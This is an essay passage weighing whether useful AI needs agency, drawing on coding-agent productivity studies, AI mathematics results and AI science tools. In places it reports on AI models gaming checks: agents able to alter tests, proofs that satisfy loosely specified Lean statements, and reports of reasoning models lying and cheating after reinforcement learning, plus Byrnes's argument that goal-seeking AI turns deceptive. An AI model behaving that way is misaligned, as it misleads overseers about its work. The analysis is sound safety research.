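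The third reader came closest to describing what happened with coding assistants. Autocomplete didn't search over plans, so it could hardly have found the plan Armstrong described. Companies gave the models access to files, then the ability to run commands, then a computer of their own, and each step saved customers some trouble. Armstrong may still be right about a tool powerful enough to consider how people could use it, but the history of coding assistants is not evidence that he is.

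### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that companies will build agents and that people don't always have to be in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023), he writes that the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk is much stronger than he is, but that he is stronger than she is when he has a forklift. He argues that a pretrained language model is a forklift for thinking, which has no goals and can add its intelligence to whatever agent uses it, human or artificial.

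His evidence was how developers spend their computing power. He estimated that pretraining took 99.9% of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5, and described the training that turned it into a chatbot as a light "adapter". Pretraining adjusts a model an enormous number of times, which he thought would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward before each adjustment. He expected that if many agents could use the same forklift, a world of many competing agents would be more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though not necessarily safer.

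Barak's argument is a good reply to Gwern's claim that agents learn better, at least for the models of 2023, which learned most of what they knew from a fixed set of text that they had no part in choosing. But the 99.9% figure is probably too high for today's reasoning models, which go through much more reinforcement learning. The share of computation is also a poor measure of influence, because a stage of training that uses little computation can still determine what a model does with its abilities.

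Barak's view strengthens the economic argument. If nearly all the cost and ability are in the passive predictor, anyone who has the predictor can cheaply turn it into an agent. A reader made much the same point in the comments, citing AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop.

### How much more useful are the agents?

Autocomplete was useful before coding agents existed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with Copilot worked 56% faster. Becker and colleagues consider this task unrepresentative and suspect that it resembled much of the AI's training data. Demirer and colleagues cite later field experiments that found a gain of about 26% from autocomplete.

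The best early experiment on more capable tools found that they made programmers slower. Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, which by then included an agent. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, yet afterwards the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. The finding is about experts working on mature projects with high standards, using the models of early 2025. It still casts some doubt on a simple version of the competition claim, in which customers switch because agents do better work, since these developers would have switched on the mistaken belief that AI made them faster.

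METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these figures, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

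People's own estimates are much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave some of the lowest estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work, possibly because they remembered the 2025 result.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, though not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two stricter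 methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company was willing to pay far more for agents, as the competition claim predicts. But it also had a productivity target to meet, so its choice may reflect management's goals as much as the products' merits.

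### The people who slow the agents down

Extra code is only valuable if somebody finishes and releases the software. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits, the small sets of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by 40% when developers used autocomplete, by 140% once they also used agents that they supervised, and by 180% once they added agents that work alone. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew while total use of new apps did not.

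Their explanation is that code and human effort are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't make up for missing human effort at all. In their model, if a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5% and the people at that stage work no more than before, multiplying the amount of code by A multiplies that output by 1/∛(0.5 + 0.5/A³). Doubling the code therefore raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

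This gives companies a strong reason to automate the human stages too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Written comments from human reviewers also became rarer, so more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, although this crude measure misses many defects. In popular public projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests. Agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

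Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is a more extreme case. In July 2026, AI agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is about 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day, too fast for anyone to read with care, so the supervisor must have relied mostly on automated checks. A port is unusually well suited to this because the old version shows what the new one should do. Few large software projects have such a complete reference to check against.

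Gwern was therefore more right about programming than the popularity of agents suggests. Companies have handed over the work and are now handing over some of the checking because people had become the slow step, which is the reason he gave.

### Why the necessity claim is still open

Autocomplete shows that an AI can be useful without choosing or carrying out a series of actions. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, because finishing a line of code is not a hard problem in Yudkowsky's sense. The later success of agents doesn't confirm the claim either, because companies preferred agents for the time they save people, and would have preferred them even if a person with a chatbot could have solved all the same problems more slowly.

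The loop contains a search, because the agent proposes edits, tests them and keeps those that pass. But a programmer who pastes every error message back into a chat window is running the same search by hand. The important question for the necessity claim is how strong the search has to be, and having a scaffold do the copying and pasting doesn't answer it.

An agent that only compares edits to a sentence splitter can do little harm, like the chess program that considers only moves on a board. If it can also run any command on a machine connected to the internet, its search could find ways to change the tests or the machine itself. Developers gave agents this wider access because it is convenient for ordinary programming, and nobody has shown that the programming required it. The tasks in Becker and colleagues' trial took about two hours each, and the participants could do them without AI.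 Even if an agent completed all of them, we still wouldn't know whether problems beyond the best human experts need a stronger kind of search.

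## What do AI results in mathematics and science show?

Open problems in mathematics test the necessity claim better than bug reports do, because experts have tried to solve them and failed. Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed their expectations for AI in mathematics and science in 2021, when there was little evidence either way. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that around that time, researchers at OpenAI were delighted that a model had scored 55% on a test of grade-school arithmetic, on which children between nine and twelve scored 60%.

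### How Yudkowsky ranked the tasks

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky said it didn't. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory. He thought a "shallow mind" might find one by learning an enormous number of fairly simple proof patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. Human mathematicians constantly pursue goals, since they prove small theorems on the way to larger ones. But an outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, might supply the direction instead. He thought such a system could plausibly be superhuman at formal proofs without being agentic.

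He thought science was riskier than mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to judge a scientific answer. An AI scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it, which a theorem prover needn't do. And designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because it means searching for a setup whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. He thought an AI that only studied data collected without its involvement would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science."

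Ngo saw these as differences of degree. Some physics is barely separable from mathematics, and a file of results from a particle collider is nothing like the stream of sights and sounds a body provides. He also said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models could only learn to reason after training on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments.

### How a prover works with a proof checker

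Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician states a theorem in it and writes the proof as a series of commands, called tactics. The computer then checks that the proof follows the rules of logic. A neural prover adds a network that suggests tactics and a search program that selects which suggestions to pursue. Polu, Han and Sutskever built an early prover of this kind at OpenAI and trained it on increasingly difficult statements.

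To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a prover might go through these steps:

1. Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved. Here a and b are even, and the goal is to show that a + b is even.
2. The network suggests several tactics and gives each a probability. One is to write a as 2m and b as 2n. Another is to use induction on a.
3. The search program tries the first tactic. Lean accepts it and returns a new goal, which is to find a number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k.
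4. The network suggests k = mn and k = m + n. The first leaves an equation that is usually false, so the search abandons it. The second leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which Lean can finish by algebra.
5. The system adds the finished proof to its training data, so the network gets better at suggesting tactics.

The network's suggestions matter because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. If a proof has 20 steps and the system considers ten tactics at each, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. At a million sequences a second, that would take about three million years. But if the right tactic is always one of the network's top two suggestions, there are only 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million, and the search takes a second. What the network learned in training can therefore replace most of the search at runtime, so a short search doesn't show that a problem was easy.

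Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known prover of this type. Its developers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean. A companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The students had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, partly because it generated variations of the problem and trained on them.

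AlphaProof searched very intensively, but this gave little reason to fear it, because the search was for complete proofs and each step, a tactic in Lean, only changed the state of a proof.

### General models overtake the provers

AlphaProof's approach led the field for about a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an unreleased OpenAI language model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025. It worked under the students' time limits, without the internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded the proofs for OpenAI and gave the model 35 points, enough for gold.

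OpenAI said it had not trained this model specifically for the Olympiad. One of its researchers said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours.

The research institute Epoch AI runs a harder test called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two sets aren't identical, but the differences between them can't explain such a large improvement.

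However, the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. Epoch also gave Astra 68 open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two, with a fixed budget for each attempt. Open problems are hard partly because people have already solved the easier ones, so this result doesn't contradict the Tier 4 score. But it shows that a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers is a poor guide to success on open ones.

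OpenAI tried its models on research problems throughout the year. In February it submitted attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In May one of its models disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

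### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from one unreleased model. In September OpenAI had credited the same model with solving a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the October release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The table gives their figures, with percentages converted into approximate numbers of problems.

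| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Problems it claims to have fully solved | about 234 |
| Problems with only special cases solved | about 100 |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |

The model therefore produced claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it tried. Newspaper reports that it solved all 372 overstate the result. The count of Lean proofs is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127, perhaps because it leaves out partial results.

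Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and that the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. But the number of errors found in four days is a poor estimate of the total, since experts may need months to read a difficult proof.

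Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof even at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

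Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a model is trying to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, and the formal statement requires only infinitely many pairs of primes p and q with q − p no greater than 2. If p and q don't have to be different, the model can take q = p every time. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would only establish that there are infinitely many primes, which has been known since Euclid. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

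A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had been handling it as a journal editor. But Michael Douglas of Harvard told reporters that the release marked a new era for mathematics, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought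 the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

In late October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not released it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. In 2021 Yudkowsky treated mathematics as the field where a computer could judge the answers. Much of the recent mathematics still depends on human readers to check it, so in this respect it is closer to what he said about science.

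### Was Ngo right about mathematics?

From the outside, the model behind the 722 manuscripts worked much like an oracle. A person gave it a problem and it returned a proof. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Navier–Stokes solution needed far more computing power and a large swarm of agents. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland warned that people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

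If most of the proofs hold up, a system has answered questions that the best human experts could not, without needing power over anything outside mathematics. That would be good evidence for Ngo's view and for Karnofsky's idea that a machine could be extremely useful just by giving answers.

AI results in mathematics do not refute Yudkowsky, who made an exception for theorem proving from the beginning. He later said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was concerned about AI designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem because it could be part of a pivotal act.

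The kind of system that succeeded is harder to reconcile with what Yudkowsky said. He had pictured the safe theorem prover as a narrow system that combined shallow patterns with a separate search, which describes AlphaProof fairly well, but general language models did better. He and Ngo had also agreed on a rough test for shallow learning, which was whether a system fails on a problem slightly outside its training data. An open problem is a demanding version of this test because the system cannot have memorized a solution. Language models sometimes pass, so they have probably learned more than the shallow patterns Yudkowsky saw in GPT-3.

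If the deeper patterns of problem-solving are also what make a system an agent, as Yudkowsky thinks, then models that have learned them are closer to being dangerous, which could weaken Ngo's case. Ngo's own warning sign has also partly appeared. Language models became good at research mathematics after developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A set of math problems is much simpler than the environments Ngo probably had in mind, where a system might have to move around and survive, but today's best models for mathematics were not trained by text prediction alone.

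The 2025 Olympiad model provides some support for the nearness claim, since the same training system also helped to produce a computer-using agent and a strong programming model. This support is limited, however, because OpenAI may have used the same method to train its models separately on programming and computer use. If so, the results are little evidence of whether mathematical skill carries over to those tasks.

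A better test would train a model only on mathematics and measure what else it became good at. Huan and colleagues (2025) did something like this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained an open model on mathematics alone in two ways. When they used reinforcement learning, the improvement carried over well to other kinds of tasks, including programming and planning for agents. When they trained it to imitate worked solutions, it often became worse at other tasks. This suggests that mathematics really is similar to other tasks, at least ones like coding and with the kind of training that now matters most. But the study did not measure deception, persuasion or breaking into computers, which are the skills the nearness claim depends on.

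The necessity claim is even harder to assess from these results. A model that works on a proof for hours presumably tries approaches and drops the ones that fail. OpenAI published compressed summaries of its attempts for only ten problems, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work was search and how much was good judgment from training. Any search may also have been restricted to proofs. If so, it gives as little reason for fear as AlphaProof's search did.

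None of the theorems comes close to Yudkowsky's threshold either. One of the more practical-sounding results is a theoretically faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that accounts for most of the world's computation. But readers quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) hadn't yet found a case where it was faster in practice. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if a theorem could save the world, he would immediately switch to working on it, but nobody has suggested one.

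### Predicting from data that already exists

In science, the closest parallel to mathematics is prediction from a large set of reliable data. The clearest case is AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding program that Yudkowsky brought up. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold compares a chain's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms and predicts the position of each atom. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public database.

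In 2020 DeepMind entered its AI system AlphaFold in a contest to predict protein structures that were not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a hard scientific problem may not require consequentialist search. The program doesn't choose its predictions based on what will happen when a scientist reads them, and it can't decide what to study next. Its training selected only for accurate protein structures, even if that training could be called a search.

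However, biologists had already done the planning. For about 50 years they had chosen proteins, grown crystals and measured them, and AlphaFold learned from the 170,000 structures that resulted. Few scientific questions come with so many solved examples, so an AI meant to answer other questions will often have to suggest which data to collect.

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, also uses existing data but gets a much vaguer task. A scientist provides a data set and a general objective. Agents based on language models then analyze the data, search the literature and propose hypotheses, repeating this cycle for up to 12 hours. They keep a shared record of their findings so that one agent can follow up another's result. In an average run, they read 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of code.

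Mitchener and colleagues (2025) asked independent scientists to check statements from reports written by Kosmos, and 79% were accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those taken from the literature, but only 58% for interpretations that combined the two. The researchers also describe seven discoveries, of which three reproduced findings from manuscripts that Kosmos had not seen during its run. They present the other four as new. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did the equivalent of six months of their own research, but METR's experiment with programmers showed that such estimates of time saved can be badly wrong.

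Interpretation is also the part of Kosmos's work that most resembles coming up with hypotheses about the real world. Yudkowsky's contrast with mathematics seems right here, because Lean rejects a bad proof but no program can reliably reject a bad interpretation of a data set. A scientist therefore has to find the two in five of Kosmos's interpretations that are wrong.

### Proposing experiments and running them

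Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses for people to test. A researcher describes a question, and several agents based on the Gemini model generate hypotheses, criticize them and compare them in pairs. The system ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, as used in chess, then revises and combines the best ones. The co-scientist is much closer than AlphaFold to the oracle in the malaria example, because it generates many options and selects those with the highest scores. But the score reflects the agents' opinion of a hypothesis, not a prediction of what would follow if people adopted it.

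Gottweis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, report several laboratory tests. One was about small pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a protein shell. After years of work, a team at Imperial College London had found that the same pieces get into many different species by borrowing tails from different viruses. Before publishing this finding, the team asked the co-scientist how the pieces do so. Two days later, the team's explanation was first on the system's list.

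A paper the team had published in 2023 already contained an important part of the answer, and the system had access to it. This makes the result less impressive, though the co-scientist still had to connect that part with the new question. (The dispute over how much Anthropic's Claude contributed to the 2026 discovery of an enzyme system is similar.) In another test, researchers at Stanford asked the co-scientist for new ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small liver-like tissues grown from human cells.

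In both cases people decided whether a suggestion was worth testing and then did the work. By contrast, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave a system based on GPT-4 access to web search, equipment manuals and a robot that dispenses liquids, and asked it to carry out two reactions that join carbon atoms. The system looked up the reactions, chose suitable chemicals from those available, calculated the amounts and wrote the program for the robot. When it used the wrong command for a heating device, it consulted the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis detected both intended products. A person still moved the plates between machines, and chemists had known the reactions for decades, so the experiment showed that the model could do laboratory work but did not show that it could discover anything new.

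In a larger experiment in 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. The model proposed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the experiment had reduced the cost by about 40% compared with the previous best method. It optimized the process for only one protein, and people still had to prepare materials and oversee the equipment.

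Yudkowsky was right that this is planning. The model picks experiments according to what they are likely to reveal, like Gwern's program that finds a melting point by choosing its own temperatures. But the laboratory could make only the mixtures it had ingredients for, so the model had a narrow range of options. This limit resembles that of an intermediate kind of system Yudkowsky described in 2021, which reasons about causes and effects only within one domain that its programmers set up in advance. GPT-5 knows about much more than protein mixtures, so in this case the limit came from the equipment rather than the model.

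This limit will be harder to keep as the questions become broader. Searching for a cheaper mixture requires a list of ingredients and their prices, but searching for the cause of a disease may require new equipment, patients, and the cooperation of other laboratories. A system that arranged all of these would be acting on people as well as chemicals. No study described here went nearly that far.

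### When the reader has to do the work

Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful plan is dangerous even on paper assumes that somebody can carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested a related question, whether AI would help beginners do work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

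Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The models could answer many questions about the procedures, but people still had to carry them out, which included keeping cells sterile for weeks. Access to the models did not make beginners measurably more likely to finish.

The trial cannot rule out a useful amount of help, because so few participants finished. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

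The result supports Shah's point that the person who carries out a plan can be a real safeguard, though here the safeguard was clumsiness, not good judgment. Clumsiness offers less protection when a model works with skilled people or controls the equipment itself, such as a robot that dispenses liquids.

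## Are assistants useful only because they imitate people?

The models behind the 2026 proofs and the coding agents all began by learning to predict human writing. Some critics think this makes their usefulness weak evidence that useful AI can be safe. They argue that people did most of the planning behind an assistant's answers, and the assistant learned to reproduce what that planning produced. On this view, such a system can stay helpful and harmless up to roughly the level of the people it copies. To go much further, it would need a strong search of its own or training that rewards results, and either would bring back the danger described in the early argument. Someone who accepts this can acknowledge everything assistants have done since 2022 and still hold the necessity claim.

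Yudkowsky made an early version of this point in his 2021 conversation with Ngo, when discussing people who hoped for a pivotal act made up entirely of predicting text. He said they were trying to get general abilities "by predicting text that is about deep / 'agentic' reasoning", which he didn't think helped. Suppose the text is an engineer's log of how she worked out why a bridge sways in the wind. She rules out traffic, checks the cables and orders a test. A program that can reliably write her next entry must be able to tell what a good engineer would try next, so it has picked up some of her ability to plan.

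### Byrnes's two sources of skill

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, gives a fuller version in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, and by a ruthless sociopath he means a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He argues that random actions would practically never build a successful company or produce a new scientific theory, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that lead to the results it aims for. The other is imitation, in which it learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does that.

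Byrnes expects consequentialist AI to be ruthless by default because a search turns mild goals into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "make the human's happiness as certain as possible", and forcibly drugging the human may score well on that goal. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". An imitator doesn't have this problem, since most of the people it copies aren't ruthless.

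He therefore agrees with the optimists that today's language models are mostly not scheming, but he is pessimistic about what comes next. If language models continue to get their abilities from imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people have written, and developers will eventually reach superintelligence with some other kind of AI. If someone does push language models to superintelligence, he thinks that will require the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, he thinks the resulting AI will be ruthless unless someone first invents a way to prevent it.

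*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why an AI would pick up good behavior by copying people but not from rewards. Pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. If the next letter in a training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in the same context. In people, hearing a word and saying it involve different signals in the brain, and people imitate someone only if they want to. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, and lose interest if someone you despise does. Byrnes thinks an AI that learned only from rewards would watch people in a detached way. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream and bothers nobody, but it would not start wanting to queue or caring about the man.

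### How much of the skill is copied?

Byrnes thinks that when a current language model produces a skillful plan, 99% of the explanation is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. His example is a model trying to write a difficult proof, and he says the figures he uses are partly made up.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
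| After training on ratings of its answers | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the table, or 95%. That share overstates pretraining's importance, because most of those 47 factors may go into learning to write readable text at all, which has little to do with mathematical ability. For comparison, the chance of typing one particular line of 35 characters by hitting the letter keys and space bar at random is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Someone who wants a proof would care more about the later stages, because raising a model's success rate from one in a thousand to 30% turns it from nearly useless into a good collaborator.

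Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes the network much less than pretraining does. Developers use relatively little computing power for RLHF and sometimes penalize the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state. They use more for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few adjustments to the network. He concludes that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens some of the model's existing patterns over others and rarely builds new ones. In 2025 he allowed that this might change if developers did much more of it. In 2026 he still held this view, citing several 2025 papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning. One reader replied that reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, so such papers may soon be out of date.

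Byrnes does think reinforcement learning has already made models somewhat less trustworthy. In his view, some of a pretrained model's good behavior would last, some would end as soon as betrayal became advantageous, and much of the rest of its behavior is incoherent. Human raters can remove the incoherence, but they can't tell the two kinds of good behavior apart. Training that rewards success by any means then favors the kind that gives way to betrayal. Byrnes compares this to an exchange rate at which developers trade trustworthiness for competence. His evidence in 2025 was limited. It included reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models, and he acknowledged that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating.

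### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The case against assistants assumes that imitation can't take a model far beyond human level. Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He asked readers to imagine predicting every next word on the internet, and to consider whether that task requires no more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

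Predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists the number 8,051 followed by its two prime factors, the author could have chosen 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a program that has read only "8,051" has to factor it. With much larger primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes practically impossible. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, while the program has to predict what they found. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the program must predict immediately. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because people can make them without understanding how their own minds work.

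Training on prediction therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has become as intelligent as the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky also thought it would be surprising if the models thought the way people do, because their task is different from being a person, and harder. This would undermine the hope that they pick up human decency by imitation. Byrnes, who is usually on the pessimistic side, rejects this argument.

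Several readers thought Yudkowsky inferred too much about the model from its training task. One objected that he had shown only that the task is prediction, not what the trained model is. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people are also predictors at one level, because they predict what they will sense next. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) proposed that a model like GPT simulates characters, some with goals and some without, and does not itself seem to be an agent overall. Yudkowsky rejected both "simulator" and "imitator" as descriptions, but his examples don't show that "simulator" is wrong.

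His examples also don't show that any model has reached superhuman skill this way, and he said himself that GPT would obviously not factor large numbers. AlphaFold is better evidence, since it learned to predict from laboratory measurements and not from people's guesses. Its skill comes neither from copying people nor from pursuing a goal, so Byrnes's two explanations don't cover every impressive AI. (He was discussing AI that could run a company for years or found a new science, which AlphaFold can't do.)

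A language model's skill at prediction may also stay hidden. If you ask an excellent predictor to continue a weak student's essay, it will write a weak essay with the mistakes that student tends to make. To get better work from it, you have to make good work the most likely continuation or train the model toward correct answers. So a model that improves a lot after reinforcement learning may have had much of the ability before that training.

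### When the copy outplays the players

Even a simple imitator can do better than everyone it imitates, provided they make different mistakes. Imagine a chess position in which every player in the training data finds the right move 40% of the time and plays each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that learns these proportions exactly and picks its moves in those proportions is also right 40% of the time, but if it always plays the most common move instead, it is right every time.

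Developers can choose a point between these two extremes with a setting called temperature. Lowering it shifts probability from unlikely moves to likely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the program squares each probability and then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Temperature | Chance of the right move |
|---|---|
| 1 (copies the players' proportions) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
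| 0.25 | 98% |
| Close to 0 (commonest move only) | almost 100% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024) with small language models that read chess games as text. They had about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained each model only on players rated up to a certain level. The models never received the rules or saw a board. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified setting where all the experts contribute equally, a model that copies the experts' proportions can never beat the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs. The improvement has to come from lowering the temperature, which works like a majority vote. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably ones where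 different players would have made different blunders.

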